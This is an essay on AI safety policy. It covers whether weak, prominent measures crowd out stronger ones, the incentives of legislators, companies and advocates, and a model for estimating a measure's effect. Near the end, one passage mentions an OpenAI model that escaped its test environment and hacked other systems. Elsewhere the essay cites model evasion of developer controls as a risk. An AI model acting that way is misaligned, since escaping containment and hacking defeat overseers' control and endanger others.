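# Prominent but small measures in AI safety policy, and whether they crowd out larger ones

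## What it means for a measure to be prominent, small, or in the way of a larger one

AI safety policy consists of the laws, agency rules, company promises and international agreements put forward to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Weak measures require little of the companies that build AI systems, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident, while strong measures can stop or substantially constrain a system's development or release. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable models, and according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

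People who want strong measures disagree about whether supporting a light transparency law helps or hinders a law that could stop a dangerous model.

The argument intensified in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have independent evaluators check companies' models and give the government a narrow power to block a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), that power would cover only a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to make that case in federal court, and no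 other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also preempt, or override, some state AI laws, which cover public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Congress already had a stronger bill before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the think tank FAI, it would license the evaluators and let the Commerce Department intervene when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, also lists a new Under Secretary who could write rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, so some of the requirements could change without another vote in Congress.

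Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the Anthropic draft was worse than inadequate. It would arguably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today, and with the state laws gone, only Congress could bring in tougher rules. The timing bothered him most. After a summer of incidents with AI systems, the policy window (a limited period in which a government is unusually ready to act on a problem) was wide open, and he thought this bill could "slam it shut".

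Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that the draft left out some things the company would ultimately want, that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that doesn't constrain regulation. He promised new preemption wording. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement at length and attacks it. Mowshowitz saw the draft as a badly chosen anchor for bargaining.

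The case for accepting the light law looked much stronger a year earlier. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) answered writers who accepted that AI could cause disasters but opposed New York's RAISE Act because they hoped for a better-drawn federal law. Salib pointed out that nobody was offering such a law, so defeating RAISE would leave no regulation at all. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He still sees no harm in endorsing RAISE or California's SB 53, because neither was competing with a stronger bill.

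These positions conflict less than they seem to. Salib and Dickens were judging light laws that had no rival, while Hashim was judging a draft that had a rival already in Congress and a clause that would override state laws. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what alternatives are available, and the rest depends on what exactly critics object to in a light measure.

### Three separate claims

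Someone who calls a measure a distraction may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the measure is prominent, or salient, meaning that people talk about it a great deal, whatever it does. The second is that its expected effect is small. The expected effect is how much the measure would reduce a stated harm, averaged over the ways things could turn out. The third is that the measure crowds out a more effective one, meaning that it lowers the chance of the more effective one becoming law.

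A measure can be prominent, small, or in the way of a larger one without being either of the others, as three hypothetical state AI bills show. A testing bill would stop the release of any model that gives real help with making a biological weapon. It is prominent because every newspaper covers it, but it would do a lot of good and doesn't block a better bill. A filing bill makes companies send the state a form that they already send to the federal government. It is small because it changes nothing, but it gets no press coverage and doesn't block a better bill either. A budget bill that only specialists read sets up a competent inspectorate, which is useful, but it also bars the state from regulating AI models in any other way for three years, which puts it in the way of larger measures.

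Congress has produced a measure similar to the budget bill, but much better known. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, explains that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when that draft appeared in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but still judged it net-negative as written because it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The safety group's complaint was about size, while Bullock's was mostly about displacement. Strong measures can also displace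 others. In September, a Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Great American AI Act also included a whistleblower clause that was similar to the filing bill. It protected only employees who report a violation of federal law, and state laws, including California's, already protect them. Bullock thought the clause added little, but he did not think it blocked any other measure.

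A measure can be small without being in the way of a larger one. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, said of SB 53 that it "does a little, not enough", a remark that ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes against the law. The remark concedes that the law's effect is small, but it isn't evidence that California would have done more without SB 53. The order of events suggests otherwise, since Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes SB 53 as that bill's watered-down successor, so SB 53 did not cause it to fail.

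### Small against which harm?

A measure is large or small only in relation to some harm. A Texas law that Bullock discusses forbids anyone to build AI to generate sexual images of children or unlawful deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Such a law can matter enormously to the people in those images, but it does little to reduce the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system, which can happen without anyone intending to make illegal images. The Great American AI Act looked large as a measure against catastrophe, but Bullock expects that it would almost certainly have preempted the Texas law, which would have been a loss to the victims of deepfakes.

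A measure's size depends on how the harm comes about, as well as on which harm it is. *In Support of SB 1047* (Aaronson, 2024) backed the California bill but admitted that it might seem basically irrelevant to anyone who expects AI to improve itself suddenly and escape human control, like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". Aaronson thought the bill would make the most difference if the dangers grew gradually and governments had time to respond. Suppose it would cut the harm by a tenth in the gradual case and by nothing in the sudden one. Two people who agree on what the bill says could then differ fourfold about its size, because someone who gives the gradual case a 20 percent chance expects a cut of 2 percent, and someone who gives it 80 percent expects a cut of 8 percent.

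Dickens and Bullock disagree about transparency partly because they judge it against different risks. Dickens is concerned with human extinction, and by that standard a duty to publish safety frameworks is "only a minor win", since most leading companies already publish them and, he expects, will drop them when they become inconvenient. Bullock considers serious risks to national security and public safety, and he gives a lot of weight to the expertise federal officials would gain by running such a scheme.

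A measure's effect can also be negative. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* presents a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose system, a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. In that model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than before. Real firms may behave differently, but the result shows that a weak rule is not necessarily harmless.

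### Plastic straws

A policy trainee in the European Parliament, who had left a well-paid job for the role, compared AI policy work to plastic straw bans in an online discussion of "safetywashing" (a term modelled on "greenwashing"). The trainee argued that the world will probably pass 1.5 degrees of warming by a wide margin despite thousands of green initiatives, because most of them never dealt with the core causes. Each straw ban, however, lets people believe they have done something meaningful. The trainee thought most of the people they had met in AI policy were making this mistake, and included their own job in the criticism.

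Another participant replied that straws are an easy case because anyone can calculate that they are a very small part of the problem. The participant said no one can calculate that policy is similarly small, because AI development might be much more careful in a more cooperative world, and indirect effects are often very large.

The reply is right about policy as a whole, but policy includes everything from a global treaty to a line of text under a chatbot window, and the importance of the treaty doesn't make the line of text important. Many of these measures may be like straw bans, prominent but small. Finding them requires estimating each measure's effect separately, at least to an order of magnitude, against the harm it is meant to address. The trainee's comparison didn't do this for straw bans, which were a response to plastic litter but were faulted in the comment for failing to stop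 global warming.

### How one measure gets in the way of another

A prominent weak measure can crowd out a stronger one by taking its place among the few issues that legislators, journalists and voters follow at a time. It can also lead people to conclude that the problem is under control because a rule exists. Advocates may use up money, staff time and favours on the weak measure that the stronger one needed. The text of the weak measure may also forbid the stronger one, usually by preemption.

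Law is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can read a bill, though courts may later dispute its meaning. Perceived sufficiency is much harder. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits of large developers from 2030. In a forum discussion, one supporter of audits worried that lawmakers elsewhere would see this requirement and not bother to require audits sooner. Someone replied that there was no obvious reason a Californian law would have that effect elsewhere. Nobody found out who was right, because the enacted law has, by ARI's account, no systematic way to verify compliance. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, but this doesn't settle the disagreement because California had no such requirement in place.

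The effort route is a special case of opportunity cost, which is what the same money, staff time or political favour would have achieved in its best other use. Every campaign has an opportunity cost, but it counts as crowding out only when the best other use was a more effective measure. Dickens thinks it usually is, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own and there may not be much time, so an hour of advocacy probably does more good when spent on strong rules. But he also notes that a group that spends most of its time on strong measures gives up very little by issuing a statement supporting SB 53, apart from some risk of muddling its message. A bill can therefore be worth a press release but not a two-year lobbying campaign.

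A weak measure can also be a stepping stone, meaning that it raises the chance or the quality of a later strong one. Dickens observes that regulators must know who is able to build superintelligent AI before they can enforce a ban on it, and somebody must run tests on models before a law can shut them down based on the results. Some direct evidence comes from Bullock, who found that parts of the Great American AI Act's transparency section come almost word for word from SB 53.

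That is good evidence that California's law improved the federal bill, since federal drafters had a text to work from, but weaker evidence that it made a federal bill more likely. Trahan wrote that she was moved to support the bill by the hacking ability of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced in April, and she might have wanted a bill just as much if California had passed nothing. Dickens looked for research on whether small rules lead to big ones and came away unsure. He could think of some weak regulations that preceded strong ones and others that didn't, and even where strong ones followed, a shift in public attitudes might have produced both.

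A law can be a useful first step in one state and still get in the way of a larger measure if Congress adopts it nationally. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard, partly because California could more easily amend it as the technology changes. The state's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, whereas updating a federal law can take years even when there is general agreement on the need. If Congress copied the text of SB 53 and also preempted the states, it would block stronger state laws, and the federal standard could take years to strengthen.

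### The measures in dispute

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four elements that recur in American state bills and in international approaches: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of what a model can do, and steps to reduce the risk. The wider debate includes other measures too. The measures below are ordered roughly by how demanding they are.

| Measure | What it involves |
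|---|---|
| Content labels and watermarks | The maker of an AI-generated image, recording or text marks it, visibly or in hidden data, so that others can tell where it came from. |
| Chatbot disclosure | A company tells its users that they are talking to a machine. |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies promise to take certain precautions, and the law does not punish them for breaking the promise. |
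| Transparency rules | A developer publishes its framework for handling catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a document on the model's abilities, limits and test results. |
| Incident reporting | A developer tells the authorities when someone steals a model or when a model behaves in a way that points to catastrophic danger. |
| Whistleblower protection | The law forbids companies to punish employees who report dangers or violations. |
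| Outside audits | An independent body judges whether a company's precautions are adequate and whether the company follows them. |
| Chip controls | A government restricts who may buy the specialised processors on which companies train and run advanced AI. |
| Stopping powers | An official or a court can block or suspend a model, or refuse it a licence. |
| International agreement | Several countries bind themselves to common limits on AI development, up to a ban on superintelligent systems. |

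## How legislators, companies and advocates settle on a measure

Measures often reach the agenda for reasons that have little to do with how much they would achieve. Legislators want something to show voters, companies prefer rules that cost them little, and advocates need causes that funders and the public will support. A measure backed for these reasons may still be a good one.

### Legislators

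The best-known account of legislators' incentives is *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), by the political scientist David Mayhew. Mayhew assumed that members of Congress care only about re-election. He expected them to spend much of their time on credit-claiming (persuading voters that they personally brought about some benefit) and position-taking (making statements or casting votes that voters will like). A member who takes a popular position wins voters' approval at once, whether or not anything changes afterwards.

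Both activities are easier with harms that voters can see. A legislator who introduces a bill against fake nude images takes a popular position right away, and can claim credit later if the police charge someone under the new law. Legislators gain much less from a law that prevents an AI catastrophe, because voters don't notice a disaster that never happened. If state legislators behave as Mayhew expected members of Congress to, they should write many bills about harms with known victims and few about catastrophes.

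State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the legislative tracker MultiState. The table compares deepfakes and companion chatbots, which are programs built for continuing, humanlike conversation, with catastrophic risk. The deepfake figures come from MultiState's earlier tally, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, and, for 2026, from the Free State Foundation (2026). The chatbot figures come from Babwah Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The description of catastrophic-risk bills as a handful each session comes from *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

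| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 301 bills, 67 or 68 laws | 188 bills by March |
| Companion chatbots | 2 laws | More than 100 bills and 14 laws by July |
| Catastrophic risk from the most capable models | A handful of bills, 2 laws | A handful of bills, 1 law |

Deepfake bills were also more likely to pass. More than a fifth of those introduced in 2025 became law, compared with less than a tenth of all other AI bills. Of the 64 deepfake laws that Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) counted by July 10, 42 covered sexually explicit material and only 8 covered political messages.

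Trackers' counts differ, especially for chatbots. The Free State Foundation found 22 chatbot bills by March 2026, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found companion-chatbot laws in twelve states by September, including the two from 2025. Babwah Brennen's figures imply a higher total because he also counted similar laws. Under any definition, there are far fewer catastrophic-risk bills than bills in either of the other two groups.

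The counts exaggerate the difference in one respect. A state's criminal law on deepfakes mostly protects people in that state, so protecting the whole country takes about fifty such laws. A few large companies build the most capable models and sell them everywhere, so one law in California can change how a model is tested before anyone in Ohio uses it. An Ohio legislator worried about catastrophe could reasonably conclude that copying California's law would add little.

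Recent incidents also shape what legislators write. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and company heads, and through the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine, a teenager. In the following legislative session, chatbots became the most active area of state AI regulation.

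The news stories may not explain all of that. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws but named child safety among the subjects the federal government should leave to the states. Babwah Brennen expects that chatbots would have drawn a lot of attention anyway, but he thinks the order may also have steered legislators towards safer subjects. Some may have chosen child safety because a law on it was less likely to end up in court.

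Legislators can give good reasons for choosing smaller measures. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes most state efforts as attempts to solve concrete problems, such as how to protect consumers and children. A girl whose classmates have passed around a fake nude picture of her has already been seriously harmed, and state criminal law is an obvious tool against that harm. Legislators also need votes. According to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, bans on election deepfakes and child sexual abuse images attracted both parties in 2025, while bills imposing strict duties on developers came mostly from Democrats. If a strict bill would have failed anyway, the deepfake bill did not crowd it out.

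Legislatures don't always have to choose between small measures and larger ones. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that by mid-September 2026, Governor Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and bills on independent audits from the same session.

### Companies

A company has reason to support a rule that costs it little, that requires what it already does, or that costs its rivals more.

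The first of these motives is easy to see in the positions of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology firms. CCIA's *2025 State Landscape* (2025) called state task forces on AI beneficial because they help legislators understand the technology and work with experts. The association also joined a coalition letter against California's AB 1064, which it said would effectively ban any chatbot that children might be able to use. A task force requires nothing of companies, whereas AB 1064 could have cut off a large group of users from a product. In December 2026, CCIA (2026) asked for "targeted, practical safeguards" and a consistent national approach, and warned against broad definitions and expansive liability. A single national standard would be cheaper to follow than fifty state ones even if it were just as strict, so asking for one doesn't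 prove that a company wants weak rules.

OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* recounts that the company endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026 after opposing earlier state bills on the most capable models. But the laws in California, New York and Illinois share nearly identical definitions and enforcement, so most of the Illinois law required things OpenAI already had to do elsewhere. OpenAI calls it "reverse federalism" when a few large states set a standard that the rest of the country follows in practice.

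But the audit requirement was new, so a company that wanted only rules it could follow cheaply would have had a reason to keep opposing the Illinois bill. OpenAI may have thought that audits were coming anyway and wanted its competitors audited too. Or it may have hoped to prevent stricter rules, or changed its mind about what was needed. The endorsement fits all of these explanations, and so does Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have bound its competitors too.

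Officials hear often from companies about what they want. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84, including 10 for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one. In 2025 the same group estimated that the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists were working on the EU's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

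Meeting counts measure access, which doesn't always bring results. The EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024, with binding duties on many of the companies that had been in those meetings. Access more likely affects what officials think is practical. If almost everyone who explains model testing to them works for a company that does it, officials will tend to treat those companies' current practice as the reasonable level to require.

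Companies can reply that they know best what developers are able to do, and that a rule protects no one if developers can't follow it. They can also say that a careful company needs rules that bind everyone, since otherwise it loses customers to less careful rivals. The second argument is good, but it favours demanding rules. A law that requires only what every leading company already does may stop them from backsliding, but it doesn't protect a company that wants to do more from losing customers to its rivals.

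### Advocates and funders

Advocacy groups need money and access to officials. ControlAI, a group that campaigns mainly in Britain, started with short campaigns on the Bletchley Park summit, the EU AI Act and deepfakes. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's current strategy, says ControlAI ran these to get its funding started. The group later raised money for a long-term campaign about extinction from superintelligent AI.

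The deepfake campaign drew criticism from people who share ControlAI's main concern. One critic accused the group of exaggerating the harm and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour replied that deepfakes make fraud and identity theft much easier and let anyone make pornography of people without their consent, which most people find abhorrent. Even if the critic was right about the group's motives, a law against deepfakes could still be a good one.

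ControlAI then changed its method and began meeting lawmakers one by one. Its staff told them directly about extinction risk and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. In little more than a year the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported the campaign. Alfour also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

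Alfour bases a broad criticism of other groups on this. He says that many policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction and advised it to talk about current issues instead. In his view, most lawmakers had never heard the argument, and once someone explained it, persuading them was the easiest step. He believes that a whole community of researchers and policy staff spent a decade finding clever alternatives to telling people plainly what it feared, because the alternatives seemed more professional and upset fewer friends at AI companies.

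Other participants in an online discussion doubted that the signatures proved so much. By one critic's count, only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the House of Lords or in the assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The critic looked up five supporters and found that only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 members of the Commons had signed a motion expressing concern that chatbots don't have to tell users clearly that they aren't human. Another participant said that signing a statement is easy for a politician, whereas voting for a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires real conviction.

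Alfour answered that the signatures were meant to test the experts' prediction, and they do count heavily against it, because they show that lawmakers will sign a statement about extinction. But the critics are right that the signatures are little indication of whether those lawmakers would use political capital on a binding law. In Mayhew's terms, both these signatures and those on the chatbot motion are position-taking. Better evidence would be a group of members who repeatedly raise the subject unprompted, or who vote for a bill their own party opposes.

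Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, has described an example of the caution Alfour objects to. About ten civil society organisations prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, meaning limits that no developer may cross. The submission referred several times to unacceptable risks but named no specific one, not even cyberattacks. The drafters worried that if they named a risk officials didn't believe in, the officials would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA argued for two weeks that the text should name the risks, then declined to sign and sent in its own.

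Segerie considers the others' bet defensible, and admits that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional. But he objects that if everyone makes the same bet, officials will never hear of the risk from the people most worried about it, and will reasonably conclude that it isn't serious. His team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found that fewer than 1 percent mentioned existential risk, although about 7 percent raised the broader idea of losing control of AI. He also notes that child safety was the main AI risk governments prioritised at a recent G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration did not mention loss of control.

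By the middle of 2026, 39 members of Congress, or about 7 percent, had publicly discussed loss of control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), up from a handful in early 2023. They were split almost evenly between the two parties.

Funders influence these choices through the work they pay for. Segerie cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, that American AI governance employs the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. He believes funders favour research partly because a failed research project only wastes money, while a failed campaign can turn a party against the cause or leave a bad law in place. Both men work in advocacy, as Segerie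 acknowledges of himself, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The ratio may help explain why a well-studied proposal can have nobody to argue for it in a legislature, but it doesn't show that there are too many researchers, since somebody has to work out what advocates should ask for.

### Should advocates raise the temperature?

Warning about extinction seems to be a poor way to get the public to act. That is a problem for groups that want public pressure, but ControlAI could avoid it by talking to lawmakers in private.

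Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

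Human extinction finished last in a British experiment, as it had in the American test. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. On the group's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The American test had no environmental theme, so the two results don't really conflict over what works best.

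Neither experiment tested support for particular laws. Someone moved by a message about children may want age checks on chatbots but have no view on whether the government should be able to block a dangerous model. The American test used a forced choice, so it shows only which messages beat the others, and even the winners might move very few people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for groups that design public campaigns, argue that mobilising people around everyday concerns will create demand for broader measures, though concern about children and chatbots has so far mostly produced laws on that subject.

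Advocates may be able to campaign on near and distant harms together, however. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. The recent incident gave campaigners a middle step that they did not have in 2023. These were focus groups, though, and a good reaction in the room may not last until an election.

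In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that advocates should be much more wary of public attention. Once voters care strongly about some aspect of AI, he says, politicians will fit it into their existing fights, and the resulting policy will depend more on the public mood than on what AI is doing. For example, if unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI. Advocates who raise the profile of an issue therefore accept a wider range of outcomes, good and bad. His main example is AI safety advocates' effort to interest Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The two then produced a proposal that he considers incoherent and gives almost no chance of passing.

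Leicht wants to avoid attention only for some policies. Others, such as large-scale redistribution in response to lost jobs, will never pass without it. Public anger also works well for stopping things, because angry people need only agree on what they oppose. A coalition that included artists in Nashville and people afraid of extinction helped defeat proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but then could not agree on what to ask for. Leicht would keep attention away from policies where an imprecise version could do more harm than good, such as international treaties and safety rules for the most capable models.

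Leicht proposes that insiders settle important questions before the public has its say. The obvious objection is that this is undemocratic, which he says troubles him too. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution, and that voters can judge them on the result, ideally around the next presidential election.

The harder objection is that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome on issues the public pays little attention to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing this, and they expect it to favour the technology industry. Leicht replies that today's advocates of regulation can bargain without a public campaign because they are well funded and well connected in Washington, unlike the small groups that once fought tobacco companies. He gives no example of a strong safety law won this way, and the campaigners he criticises can't yet point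 to one won through public pressure.

Leicht accepts that it is rational for advocates to turn to the public when a company opposes every compromise, and he tells companies to expect worse regulation later if they refuse to bargain now. His advice therefore works only if both sides take it. If advocates keep quiet while companies lobby against every binding rule, they give up their main source of pressure and get nothing in return.

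## How to estimate what a measure would achieve

A measure's popularity with voters, companies or funders is a poor guide to how much harm it would prevent, so anyone choosing between measures has to estimate that separately. A rough but workable method is to start with the size of the risk and multiply it by a fraction for each way in which a measure can fall short:

effect = R × s × c × k × e × n × d

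R is the chance that a stated harm happens within a stated period if nobody takes the precautions the measure requires. The other letters are fractions between 0 and 1, except that e is negative if the measure backfires.

- s is the share of the risk that arises in a way the measure deals with. A law on biological weapons does nothing about cyberattacks.
- c is coverage, the share of the relevant activity to which the law applies. Several laws apply only above a threshold of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), so they miss a dangerous model that took less.
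- k is compliance, the share of the covered activity in which companies obey.
- e is the fraction of the risk that disappears where companies do obey.
- n is the counterfactual share, the part of the effect that would not have come about without the measure. If most companies already take a precaution, a law requiring it has a low n.
- d is durability, the share of the period's risk that falls while the law is in force and still fits the technology. A law that takes two years to start, or that Congress overrides after three, has a lower d.

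### Two invented laws

Suppose some catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next ten years, and a legislature could pass either of two laws against it. The weak law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. The strong law requires them to get a regulator's approval before they release a powerful model. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Factor | Weak law | Strong law | Reason for the difference |
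|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 0.10 | Both laws address the same harm. |
| s | 0.5 | 0.8 | A regulator who must approve every model can look into more kinds of danger. |
| c | 0.9 | 0.8 | Legislators exempt more developers from a burdensome rule. |
| k | 0.8 | 0.7 | Companies gain more by evading the strong law. |
| e | 0.05 | 0.5 | A report removes little danger by itself, while a refusal keeps a model off the market. |
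| n | 0.3 | 0.95 | Most leading developers already publish frameworks, but hardly any would wait for permission unless they had to. |
| d | 0.8 | 0.6 | The strong law takes longer to set up and attracts more attempts at repeal. |
| Effect | 0.043 percentage points | 1.28 percentage points | |

The weak law lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 9.96 percent, and the strong law lowers it to about 8.72 percent, a reduction roughly 30 times as large. Nearly all of the difference comes from e and n, which together make the strong law's effect 32 times as large, while the other factors almost cancel out. Whether the weak law covers 80 or 90 percent of developers makes very little difference to the risk in this example.

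### Adding the chance of success

Advocates can choose which law to campaign for, but they can't guarantee that it passes. Suppose the same budget would raise the weak law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points or the strong law's by half a point. The weak law's campaign would then reduce expected risk by 0.20 × 0.043, or 0.0086 points, and the strong law's by 0.005 × 1.28, or 0.0064 points. The weak law's campaign would achieve slightly more, even though the law itself would reduce risk by only about a thirtieth as much.

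This margin is too small to rely on. If the strong campaign raised its law's chance by 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would be the better choice, and no campaigner can tell those two figures apart. But the example shows how a sensible person can believe strong laws are far better and still spend the year campaigning for a weak one.

So far we have assumed that neither law affects the other. If passing the weak law makes the strong one less likely to pass, we have to subtract that loss from the weak law's gain of 0.043 points. Each percentage point taken off the strong law's chance loses 0.01 × 1.28, or 0.0128 points. The weak law therefore does net harm if it cuts the strong law's chance by more than 0.043 / 0.0128, or about 3.4 percentage points.

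These are percentage points, so the strong law's starting chance matters a lot. If that chance were only 2 percent, the weak law could not lower it by 3.4 points, and passing the weak law would do good whatever its effect on the strong one. Salib made roughly this argument for the RAISE Act when no better bill was on offer. If the strong law had a 30 percent chance, a fall to 26 percent would be enough to make the weak law a mistake, and nobody watching a legislature could detect a change that small. By contrast, a preemption clause can eliminate a state law's entire chance at once.

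The break-even is lower if the strong law would contain everything in the weak one, because the weak law then adds something only when the strong law fails. If the strong law still had a 20 percent chance after the weak law passed, the break-even would fall to about 2.7 points. If the weak law instead raises the strong law's chance by 3.4 points, it does about twice as much good as its own provisions would alone.

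Even if the weak law reduces the strong law's chance of passing by much less than the break-even amount, that can change what an advocate should do. With these numbers, once the reduction reaches about 0.9 percentage points, the strong campaign becomes the better use of the budget, although the weak law would still be worth having.

### How far the answer can move

The factors that matter most in the example, e and n, are also the hardest to estimate. Incident reports might lead companies to fix so many faults that the weak law's e is 0.2, and most companies might stop publishing their frameworks without the weak law, which would put its n at 0.6. The regulator might approve almost every model because nobody can tell which ones are dangerous, which would put the strong law's e at only 0.1. The estimates could also all be wrong in the opposite direction. The table changes only these factors.

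| Assumptions | Weak law's effect | Strong law's effect | Better campaign | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind to the weak law (e = 0.2, n = 0.6; strong law's e = 0.1) | 0.35 points | 0.26 points | Weak, by far | None |
| As first assumed | 0.043 points | 1.28 points | Weak, narrowly | 3.4 points |
| Kind to the strong law (e = 0.01, n = 0.1; strong law's e = 0.8) | 0.003 points | 2.04 points | Strong, by far | 0.14 points |

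Under the first set of assumptions the weak law does more good than the strong one, and under the last it does about a seven-hundredth as much. A much smaller change, lowering the weak law's n from 0.3 to 0.2, is enough to switch the choice from the weak campaign to the strong one.

Someone who wants to settle the matter should therefore focus on e and n. n is easier to investigate, because how companies behave before a law is passed, or in places without one, is some guide to what they would do anyway.

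### Asking experts

Researchers can't measure e directly for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they usually ask specialists. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, biological and similar weapons, and discrimination.

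Incident reporting, combined with sharing information about security threats, did best. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that it would work. Outside audits before release got 62 to 87 percent. The figure was 51 to 78 percent for thresholds set by a third party that would force a company to halt development as soon as a model crossed them.

The survey measured agreement, not the size of each measure's effect, so it doesn't show that reporting an incident does more good than stopping a dangerous model. A specialist who thinks incident reporting removes 2 percent of a risk and one who thinks it removes 60 percent can both tick "agree". A power to stop dangerous models might get less agreement and still have a much larger average estimated effect, if those who believe in it expect it to reduce the risk greatly.

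Uuk and colleagues also told the specialists to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw them. These assumptions are reasonable for judging a measure's merits, but they set k close to 1 and leave out n and d, the factors through which a weak law may lose most of its effect. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and just 8 percent of participants worked in industry, where people know most about what companies would do without a law. The four risks did not include loss of control of an AI system.

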